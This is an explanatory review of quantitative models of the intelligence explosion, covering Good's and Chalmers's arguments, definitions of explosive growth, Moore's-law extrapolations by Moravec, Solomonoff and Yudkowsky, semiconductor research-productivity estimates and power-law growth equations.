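# Quantitative models of accelerating AI progress and the intelligence explosion argument

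## The argument, its premises and the kinds of growth it could mean

An intelligence explosion is a sharp speed-up in artificial intelligence (AI) progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The idea is about as old as the field, and the version most people still quote comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965, describes an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

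Good's premises do not support the word "unquestionably". They imply that a machine can design a better one, but not how much better it will be or how long the design will take. They can therefore all be true without an intelligence explosion, as two examples show. Suppose, following an example in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, that the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Starting from 100, capability rises to 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6. Every machine designs a better one, without end, but capability never exceeds about 121.4. Or suppose that each machine is 10% better than the last, but each design takes twice as long as the one before, starting at one year. Capability, again starting from 100, reaches 161 after five designs, which take 31 years.

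Chalmers, a philosopher, called the assumption that rules out the first case the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought it was the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the same point with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer than one.

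### Six premises

Written out so that one can check each step, the argument needs six premises.

1. AI capability has a place on a numerical scale.
2. AI systems can do AI research.
3. Better AI systems add more research effort, meaning the effective amount of human and AI labour that goes into improving AI.
4. The added effort outpaces the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.
5. Neither the other inputs to research nor the time that each round takes holds progress back.
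6. There is much room for improvement before a ceiling, a level that no system can exceed with the resources at hand.

Chalmers pointed out that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm. He avoided the problem by replacing "intelligence" with a specific capacity, such as programming ability, where more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems that have it. That capacity will explode, and so will any other capacity that rises with it. It is an open question which other capacities do, and Chalmers found the idea more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

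Good did not have to argue for the second premise, because he defined his machine as better than people at everything. Real systems have taken over research piecemeal. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites two companies' reports about their own research. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. OpenAI reported that AI systems routinely finish research tasks that would take its staff days. People disagree about what such reports mean. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the start of Good's feedback loop and others who see ordinary tooling, comparable to the move from paper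 to digital spreadsheets.

The third premise depends on software being easy to copy. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, according to GovAI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Better systems would then enlarge that workforce again.

Premise 4, that a bigger workforce produces faster progress, is the most sharply disputed. Modellers express it as a returns ratio, which compares the speed-up from extra effort with the rate at which improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky gave a numerical version of the pessimistic case, though he did not share that view. If performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work give a return of 6.908. Adding that return to the 1,000 units raises the next return only to 6.915, and repeating the step gives 6.915 again, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

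Some evidence supports that picture. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold rise, while exponential hardware gains brought only linear gains in performance on problems such as chess, Go and weather prediction. A 2018 blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. Its author found this very plausible but conceded that nobody can know for sure. However, the chess evidence depends heavily on premise 1, because the linear trend is partly an artefact of the Elo scale used to measure players' strength. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that Elo is the logarithm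 of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same machines have improved exponentially.

On premise 5, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists what might run short: human labour for the tasks AI cannot do, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. The generation time, from one system's research to an improved system doing the research, can also delay progress. On premise 6, Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits of what is physically possible. Ord warns that even if Chalmers is right, an explosion could stall far below those limits, at the best that current kinds of chip, algorithm or training data allow.

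Feedback requires both the second and third premises. If only the fourth fails, the feedback eventually fades, though perhaps only after a burst of very fast progress, since suddenly adding millions of researchers would speed up research even if each discovery were harder than the last. Whether such a burst counts as an explosion depends on how the word is defined, and a precise definition requires a few terms for growth.

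### Growth rates, doubling times and the derivative

A is the level of AI capability on some scale, set at 100 today. The growth rate is the gain over a period as a percentage of A at the start of that period, so a rise from 100 to 120 in one month is a growth rate of 20% a month. The table shows three paths.

| Month | Fixed gain: A | Growth rate | Exponential: A | Growth rate | Superexponential: A | Growth rate |
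|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 120 | 20% | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 140 | 16.7% | 144 | 20% | 132 | 20% |
| 3 | 160 | 14.3% | 172.8 | 20% | 171.6 | 30% |
| 4 | 180 | 12.5% | 207.4 | 20% | 240.2 | 40% |

On the first path, A gains 20 points every month. Those 20 points are a shrinking share of the total, so the growth rate falls. On the second path, the growth rate stays at 20%, so growth is exponential. The doubling time, which is how long A takes to double, is also constant at 3.8 months, whether A is going from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. On the third path, the growth rate rises by ten percentage points a month. A starts out growing slowest on this path but is ahead of the other two by month 4.

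In everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast", but exponential growth can be slow. The CITP post gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

Most models of AI progress use the growth rate at an instant, which is calculated from the derivative. The derivative of A, written dA/dt, is the speed at which A is changing at a given moment, like the reading on a speedometer. At the start of the exponential path, A gains 20 points over the first month. Over the first day it gains 0.61 points, a pace of 18.3 points a month, and over the first hour the pace is 18.2. As the interval shrinks, the pace approaches the derivative, about 18.23 points a month. This is below 20 because the early gains themselves grow before the month ends. Dividing the derivative by A gives the growth rate at that instant, about 18.2%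 a month.

### Three senses of "explosion"

In the weakest sense, compressed progress, years of progress at the earlier pace happen within months. This is GovAI's definition. Ord's example is a tenfold speed-up, which would deliver a decade of human-only progress every year. If A used to double each year, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, it would now double every 1.2 months. The growth rate jumps once and is then constant again. It could even fall after the jump, as it would if the 20 points a month in the table became 200. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* lists a similar case, a permanent rise in the economic growth rate, among the possible effects of AI. It compares this with the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to over 2% a year.

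In superexponential growth, the middle sense, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so doublings come faster and faster. The third path in the table uses Ord's example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the pattern continued, A would be about 310 times its starting level after a year. In the hundredth month it would grow by 1,000%, but it would still be finite then and in every later month.

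A growth rate can keep rising and still level off. If it climbs from 20% to 22%, 23% and 23.5% and flattens out below 24%, the path ends up as ordinary exponential growth, so Ord's stricter definition requires the growth rate to eventually exceed every fixed level. Superexponential growth can also be slow for a very long time. A growth rate that starts at 1% a year and gains 0.1 percentage points each year is superexponential, but it takes 50 years to reach 6%. The middle sense is a stronger claim about the shape of the curve than the weakest one, but it does not guarantee that anything dramatic happens soon.

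Singular growth, the strongest sense, means that A passes every finite level before a fixed date. In one example, A starts at 100, the first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A reaches 200 at month 12, 400 at month 18, 800 at month 21 and 1,600 at month 22.5. Any number of doublings takes less than 24 months in total, so A passes every finite level before month 24.

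If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months, the times still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The fourth doubling ends at month 25, the tenth at month 35 and the hundredth at month 62. This growth is superexponential, but there is no date by which A has passed every level. Growth is singular only if the doubling times shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite.

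Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity this way. People who use equations for singular growth typically expect them to stop fitting before the date when they reach infinity. Trammell and Korinek, following earlier work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, similarly distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate of economic output rises without bound over time, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

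Writers on AI have not agreed on one of these senses. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for singular growth, so what GovAI calls an explosion might not count as one under their definition. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research institute that has published several of the recent models, sets no threshold and calls any exact one "fairly arbitrary".

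This looseness also affects the evidence about what experts think. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, and found those in academia more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. They had told participants that an intelligence explosion means "exponential growth" in capabilities that past some point needs no human intervention. Exponential growth is weaker than the middle sense and, at a low enough rate, weaker than all three. The split is therefore evidence of general attitudes among those interviewed, but much weaker evidence of which kind of growth the academics doubt.

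### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement", the phrase that usually accompanies "intelligence explosion", is even less settled. Two of the Cunningham paper's co-authors found three competing uses in a note published by METR, an organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the phrase for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause superexponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

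Ord belongs with the first group because he counts cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations from 1965 onwards, records Clark separating a "maximalist" version, in which a system autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies become more productive at a compounding rate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that technical labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" also lump together fundamentally different ambitions.

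Across the three uses of the phrase, more autonomy does not necessarily mean faster growth. Machines that work with no human help could still produce the series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% gains that stops short of 122. Growth could also accelerate while people still do much of the research, if the feedback through the automated part is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues do not use the phrase in a technical sense. They ask instead whether the growth rate rises with the level of the technology when the supply of human researchers and computing power is fixed.

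## Extrapolating from Moore's law

Some of the first people to model an intelligence explosion quantitatively used figures from the computer industry. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the term loosely for growth in computing speed or in computing power per dollar. Writers in the 1980s and 1990s drew two conclusions from it: that the trend would continue until computers matched the human brain, and that it would speed up once the engineers designing the chips were themselves programs running on those chips. Only the second is an argument for an intelligence explosion, and it requires an additional assumption about research.

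### Carrying the trend forward

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an influential comparison of computers with brains in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computing would do the work of the retina and scaled that up to the whole brain, which gave about 10 trillion operations a second. Computers would reach that speed around 2010 if the hardware trend continued. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a figure a thousand times higher, 10,000 trillion calculations a second, and thought that simulating neurons in more detail would take even more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared several such estimates with the hardware trend in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

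Errors in estimating the brain's computing power affect the forecast date less than their size suggests. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or less than seven years. The thousandfold gap between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates moves it by ten doublings, or 20 years.

Software is a bigger problem. In 2010 the fastest supercomputers ran at more than a hundred times Moravec's threshold, but nobody had a program that could make them think like a person. Chalmers argued that year that software was the main bottleneck and that hardware extrapolation was therefore "not a good guide" to when human-level AI would arrive.

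The hardware trend could also stop, since any one way of making computers eventually runs out of improvements. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarises Kurzweil's answer, which is that a new method takes over whenever an old one has exhausted its potential, so exponential growth continues. Kurzweil also claimed that these switches are becoming more frequent, and he based this on a list of evolutionary turning points collected by Theodore Modis. Modis had found that an S-shaped curve fitted the list best, with the present about halfway up, but Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Critics questioned Kurzweil's methods and the independence of the data. Because the same list has been used to support both a coming slowdown and a continuing acceleration, it is weak evidence for either.

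If Moore's law continues and the necessary software is developed, human-level AI will become possible at some date and cheaper after that. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how the AI affects the trend.

### Running the designers on the chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the shortest version of the speed-up argument in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. In its opening lines, reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), he starts from the claim that computing speed doubles every two years, then changes this to two years "of work", and then to two "subjective years" of work. A subjective year is the amount of thinking that a person does in a year. The three statements are equivalent for human engineers, but they differ for an AI engineer running at twice human speed, because it gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

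Suppose AI systems match human chip designers today and take two years to double the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. The next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, computer speed grows without limit within four years, which makes the growth singular.

Chalmers named this the speed explosion and noted that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since either can happen without the other. But the two combine well. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, and needs two subjective years to design its successor, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations, with about a day and a half left, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as the first but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Most of the gain in intelligence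 would have to come in that last day and a half, as the time per generation shrank from hours to minutes and then seconds.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presented a version of the argument that accounted for money eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, started from a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Training the first such machine is expensive, but the next needs only a copy of its memory. A fixed budget therefore buys more and more artificial computer scientists as hardware gets cheaper, and they help make hardware cheaper.

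Let E be research effort, which in this model is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines. Let A be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Solomonoff's two equations are then:

dE/dt = R × A

(dA/dt)/A = k × E

In the first equation, R is the rate of spending on AI computers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. In the second equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles A every four years, so k is 0.173. A community twice as large would double A every two years.

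The equations combine into one. The speed at which E grows is R × A, so that speed itself changes at the rate R × dA/dt. By the second equation, this is R × A × k × E, or k × E × dE/dt, which is also the rate at which kE²/2 changes. So dE/dt and kE²/2 always rise by the same amount, and with the starting values this gives:

dE/dt = k(E² − 1)/2 + R

The square makes the model explosive. Once E is large, a community ten times the size grows about a hundred times as fast. For any positive R, E becomes infinite at a finite date.

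| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's printed date | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

His printed dates are all slightly late, but the difference doesn't matter. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. In the middle case, E takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold, so nearly all the growth comes in about the last year.

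Solomonoff put dates on the middle case. He guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them, enough to match the community, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives R = 0.1 and an "infinity point" about 11 years later. He did not expect an actual infinity, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in that time. In an afterthought, he conceded that his cost for one brain might be three to ten times too low, which at his rate of progress would mean a delay of 6 to 13 years. But he thought he had also overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community, by at least enough to cancel the delay. He was much less certain about the software, and estimated that the general theory of problem solving, which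 he considered the critical bottleneck, could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

### How much research each doubling takes

Yudkowsky and Solomonoff both assume that every doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research, which is two subjective years for Yudkowsky and four years of work by the original community for Solomonoff. The assumption is easy to miss because human engineers kept up a steady pace of doubling for decades, but each doubling could have taken more work than the last if the number of engineers was rising. The economist Hanson (1996) replied to Yudkowsky on a mailing list that the argument needed more detail to show that computing power doubles every two subjective years.

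If each doubling of speed needs s times as much research as the one before, and designers work twice as fast after each doubling, then each doubling takes s/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes s years, the third takes s²/2 years, and so on. When s is below 2, these times add up to 4/(2 − s) years.

| s | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All doublings |
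|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.14 | 2 years | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 4.65 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | no finite date |
| 2.5 | 2 years | 2.5 | 3.13 | 3.91 | no finite date |

At s = 2, the rising difficulty exactly cancels the rising speed, and computing power keeps doubling every two years. When s is above 2, progress slows even though the designers keep getting faster. Solomonoff's model has the same threshold. With s = 2, the research needed for each doubling rises in proportion to A, so his second equation becomes dA/dt = k × E. A then grows at a rate proportional to E, and E at a rate proportional to A, so both grow exponentially.

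The semiconductor industry's history gives an estimate of s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares growth in chip density, which it takes to be a constant 35% a year, with the research effort behind it. According to slides by Bloom and colleagues, the paper measures effort by the research spending of Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than 25 other firms, weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents. It finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The American Economic Association puts the matching fall in research productivity at 6.8% a year.

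At 6.8% a year, the number of researchers takes 42.5 years to grow 18-fold, which is about the length of the record from 1971. Density growing continuously at 35% a year doubles every 1.98 years, or about 21.5 times in 42.5 years. Each doubling took the same time, so the research per doubling also rose 18-fold. The value of s is therefore the 21.5th root of 18, or about 1.14.

Spread over 21 doublings, an 18-fold rise in research effort delays the explosion only slightly, from 4 years to about 4.65. For s to reach 2, the research behind a doubling would have had to rise more than two million-fold over the same period. The estimate is also fairly insensitive to how effort is measured. Two earlier drafts of the work by Bloom and colleagues gave rises of more than 25-fold and more than 75-fold, which make s about 1.16 and 1.22 over the same number of doublings. Even the larger value gives a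 total of only about 5.1 years.

DeLong (2017), another economist, objected to describing this record as ideas getting "harder" to find. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, a rise of more than 30 million-fold. He was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density would take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. Per transistor added, research had become far more productive. Both descriptions are correct, but the recursive argument depends on research per doubling, because a doubling of the chips is supposed to double the speed of the designers.

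### Chips, factories and thinking speed

That supposition is the weakest part of the calculation. Bloom and colleagues measured the number of transistors on a chip, and a chip with twice the transistors does not necessarily run a given mind twice as fast. Leitl (1996) raised a version of this problem on the same mailing list as Hanson. He claimed that chip progress was already in its "saturation zone", which the later record of density contradicts. His other complaint does not depend on whether density keeps growing. He said that processors were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory, which made extra processing power hard to use.

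If each doubling of density multiplies the speed of research by m, each doubling takes s/m times as long as the last. Yudkowsky's argument assumes m = 2. With s at 1.14, lowering m to 1.3 raises the total time from under 5 years to about 16, and lowering it to 1.2 raises the total to 40. If m is 1.14 or less, the total is infinite. The conclusion therefore holds even if s is off by a fairly large amount, but a value of m not far above 1 would greatly delay the predicted date or rule out a finite one, and the semiconductor record does not measure m.

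Past progress in chips provides little evidence about m for AI engineers, even though human engineers already use computers in their work. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) asks what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if someone gave them sealed computers from 2018. He said he could not answer because he had not worked at Intel, but he thought it badly wrong to expect the older computers to slow progress to its 1998 level, measured in transistors added per year. If he is right, better tools have had only a modest effect on the pace. This does not show that m is low for AI engineers, because a person with a faster computer still thinks at the same speed.

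Bloom and colleagues measured growth in effort as more researchers rather than faster ones. If large teams duplicate each other's work, a small team thinking 18 times as fast would have made more progress than the 18-fold rise in researchers did, and the true s for faster thinkers would be below 1.14. Solomonoff suspected that machines would not have this problem at all. He thought that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, because its parts can share information in full detail while human scientists have to talk.

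Research spending does not include the cost of building chip plants, so an s of 1.14 leaves that cost out. In the 1.14 row of the table, the sixth doubling would begin after about 4.4 years and take 44 days. If each generation of chips needs new plants and the plants cost no more than before, the industry would by then have to spend on construction at about 17 times its usual annual rate. Solomonoff assumed a constant budget for buying computers and took for granted that someone would be able to make them. According to Sandberg, Hamacher objected that models of this kind ignore competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. Hamacher proposed instead a market in which supply and demand repeatedly adjust to the last price. Such a market can settle down, cycle or become chaotic, and in a chaotic one small uncertainties grow so quickly that nobody can forecast far ahead. This casts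 more doubt on any particular date than on the prospect of fast growth.

Money cannot shorten every step. On Yudkowsky's original schedule, the 21st doubling takes one minute, in which the designers would have to finish a chip, have it made and start running on it. If making and installing each generation of chips took three months however fast the designers thought, computing power could never double more than once every three months, and growth would end up exponential. Physical limits would eventually stop growth and prevent a singularity, but progress could still be much faster than in the past. With s at 1.14 and room for only ten more doublings, computing power would rise about a thousandfold in 4.6 years, compared with 20 years at the historical pace.

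Hanson's other objection in 1996 was that computer power is not the same as smartness. A reply on the mailing list later that day said it does not have to be, because the argument starts with machines about as intelligent as people, and from there speed alone is enough. The chip record gives this reply some support, since people of ordinary human intelligence achieved more than 21 doublings by putting in more and more work. The reply is less convincing for research that depends on experiments. An engineer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a test chip to come back from the plant, because thinking cannot always replace the test.

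Two years after the essay, in a message titled *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) said that the four-year schedule illustrated positive feedback but did not describe a plausible situation. He wrote that nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would continue forever or that AI systems would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still considered the projection pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. He later marked the essay obsolete, and its forecast of a singularity by 2021 failed.

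### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives a smoother version of the argument, in which the designers upgrade continuously instead of waiting for a full doubling. W is the world's knowledge and A is computing speed. Each additional unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so A = exp(W). Moravec scaled the units of time and knowledge so that no constants appear.

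When people work unassisted at a steady pace, W rises at a constant rate and A grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. When computers do all the research, W rises at a rate equal to A, and A goes to infinity in a finite time. Moravec thought a mixture of the two cases was the most realistic, with dW/dt = 1 + A, where the 1 stands for the people's contribution. Progress then looks like Moore's law for a long time before growth becomes noticeably faster than exponential.

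If the doubling time is two years when humans do all the research, Moravec's equation puts the singularity 2.9 years after computers take over all the research at human speed. Yudkowsky's figure is 4 years. Moravec's is shorter because every small improvement takes effect at once. If people and computers both do research, the singularity comes exactly two years after the computers' contribution equals the people's. All of these dates assume that a doubling always needs the same amount of research.

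Moravec thought that A = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". He had assumed independent inventions, such as a better sorting algorithm and a denser circuit design, that multiply each other's benefits. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge takes computing power. So he tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. With A = exp(√W), 100 units of knowledge give a speed of about 22,000 instead of a number with 44 digits, but the model still produces a singularity. So does A = W², which would hold if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers in simple proportion. Growth becomes exponential only with A = W.

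Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located the boundary more exactly. In this model, A grows at a rate equal to A raised to some power. The singularity comes after 1 unit of time if the power is 2, 10 units if it is 1.1, and 100 units if it is 1.01. Moravec had been surprised that a power as low as 2 was enough, and now found that any power above 1 was enough.

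When the power is close to 1, this result matters less than it seems. With a power of 1.01, A has grown by a factor of about 10³⁰ by the halfway point, while its growth rate has only doubled. Any real technology would hit a limit long before anyone could tell the curve from an exponential.

In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil doubted that the power was above 1, saying this was hard to justify on theoretical grounds. He gave the example of the internet, whose value to him rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Multiplying by the number of users gives a total value of n log n. This kind of growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time, as Moravec confirmed for a similar equation in a 2003 note. However, Kurzweil's example concerns a network's value to its users, and chip research need not follow the same rule. He also tentatively ruled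 out faster growth because he thought infinite information was unlikely. That is a reason to expect the equations to fail eventually, but it is little evidence about how they behave before then.

He suggested that empirical data might be enough to justify this intermediate kind of growth. Semiconductor data alone are not enough, because the result also depends on how much denser chips speed up research. In Moravec's terms, an s of 1.14 corresponds to a power of about 1.8 if doubling chip density doubles research speed, and to about 1.07 if it increases research speed by only a fifth.

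## Equations in which the rate of progress depends on the level reached

Moravec's last model belongs to a larger family of equations, which all have the form:

dA/dt = f(A)

A is again AI capability, and f(A) is the speed of progress at level A. If f(3) = 2, a system at level 3 is improving by 2 units a year. Because the speed depends only on A, the equation assumes that the number of human researchers and the stock of computers either stay fixed or depend only on A. It also assumes that a higher A affects progress immediately, with no delay while the next system is being built.

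Growth in A is superexponential only if the rate of progress, f(A), rises more than in proportion to A, so that the growth rate, f(A)/A, rises too. Smarter systems can improve faster without meeting this condition. If f(A) = √A, for example, a system at level 100 gains 10 units a year and a system at level 10,000 gains 100, but the smarter system's growth rate is only 1% a year, compared with 10% for the other.

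### From verbal arguments to f(A)

Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies that if the first machine can design one that is 10% better than itself, each of its successors can do the same, so A rises by 10% with every design.

The thesis places no limit on how long a design takes. If every design takes a year, f is roughly proportional to A and growth is exponential. If the time is inversely proportional to A because smarter machines work faster, f is proportional to A² and A becomes infinite in a finite time. If the time is proportional to A because better machines are more complicated, f is constant and A grows linearly. The thesis is true in all three cases. It would also be true if the first machine could only design one 90% as good as itself, in which case every generation would be worse than the last.

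Yudkowsky's formulation is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. His comparison with a nuclear pile shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return per round. In the first self-sustaining man-made chain reaction, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth is exponential in both cases, as it is with any constant return above 1 unless the rounds get shorter.

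Yudkowsky added what he called "folding in" to get faster growth. He started from human evolution, where he saw no sign that each step up in intelligence had taken ten times as long as the last. He concluded that intelligence had risen linearly, or moderately faster than linearly, with total selection pressure. A self-improving AI would follow a similar curve, but at a speed set by its own intelligence.

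This can be put into an equation. Let X be the total improvement effort so far, let A = X^m, and let effort accumulate at a rate equal to A. Then:

dA/dt = m × A^(2 − 1/m)

Growth is exponential in the linear case, m = 1. With m = 1.25, A is raised to the power 1.2 and growth is singular. With m = 0.8, the power is 0.75 and growth is slower than exponential. "Linear or moderately superlinear" therefore covers both exponential and singular growth. The fossil record is much too rough to distinguish an m of 1 from an m of 1.25. Yudkowsky admitted that it was hard to quantify, and thought the difficulty curve for engineers was almost certainly different from the one for evolution.

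Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, including the system's own, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If optimization power is proportional to the level of intelligence, A, and recalcitrance is constant, A grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as A^0.2, the rate of change is proportional to A^0.8, and if recalcitrance falls as A^−0.4, the rate is proportional to A^1.4.

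The formula is a useful reminder that effort and difficulty both matter, but it can't be used to predict progress until someone specifies how each depends on A, because any f can be written as such a ratio. Effort and difficulty are also hard to measure separately, since the same rate of progress could come from a lot of effort on a hard problem or a little effort on an easy one.

### Solving the power-law case

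Most modellers make f a power of A:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k scales the rate of progress, and p is the growth exponent. In most recent models, p depends on both research effort and rising difficulty, but the solutions for a given p are the same whatever determines it.

At level A, a small gain dA takes dA/(kA^p) years. Adding up these times from a starting level of 1 gives the time needed to reach any level A:

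t = (1 − A^(1−p)) / (k(p − 1)), if p is not 1

t = log(A)/k, if p = 1

Here log is the natural logarithm. With k = 0.5 a year, A initially grows at 50% a year for every value of p, but the paths soon separate.

| Growth since the start | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Tenfold | 5.8 years | 4.6 years | 3.0 years |
| Hundredfold | 15.1 years | 9.2 years | 4.2 years |
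| Thousandfold | 29.8 years | 13.8 years | 4.7 years |
| Millionfold | 148 years | 27.6 years | 4.98 years |
| Every finite level | never | never | 5 years |

When p is above 1, A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows, so t can never exceed 1/(k(p − 1)). With k = 0.5 and p = 1.4, this limit is 5 years. The solution can also be written as A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^2.5, which grows without bound as t approaches 5. The first doubling takes 1.2 years, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

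At p = 1, A = e^(0.5t), which is ordinary exponential growth. At p = 0.8, A = (1 + 0.1t)^5, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The growth rate falls from 50% a year to 13% by the time A has grown a thousandfold, but A never levels off. Ord points out that diminishing returns can't stop growth in a power-law model, because they weaken progress by the same proportion with every tenfold gain. Chalmers's shrinking series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% gains requires a different f.

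The two parameters correspond to different senses of "explosion". Compressed progress needs only a jump in k. If k rose from 0.5 to 5 with p still at 0.8, the thousandfold gain would take 3 years instead of 30, even though the growth rate would fall throughout. Superexponential growth requires p to be above 1, which in a power-law model also makes growth singular, meaning that A passes every finite level by some finite date. This singularity comes from the choice of a power law, and other equations can produce superexponential growth without it.

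### The general test for singular growth

Ord drops the power law and asks what any f must satisfy for A to diverge. At level A, each additional unit of capability takes 1/f(A) years. The total time to pass every level is therefore

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

If this integral is finite, growth is singular and t* is the date of divergence. If it is infinite, A stays finite at all times, however fast it grows. Ord also requires f to be positive at every level above the start, because A gets stuck at any level where f is zero. This is one way to express Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving system will either hit a bottleneck it can't pass without outside help or break through to very fast growth.

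The integral is easiest to understand one tenfold gain at a time. With f(A) = 0.5A, every tenfold gain takes 4.6 years, so the total time for infinitely many gains is infinite. With f(A) = 0.5A^1.4, the first three gains take 3.0, 1.2 and 0.48 years. Each gain takes about 40% as long as the one before, so infinitely many gains take 5 years in total.

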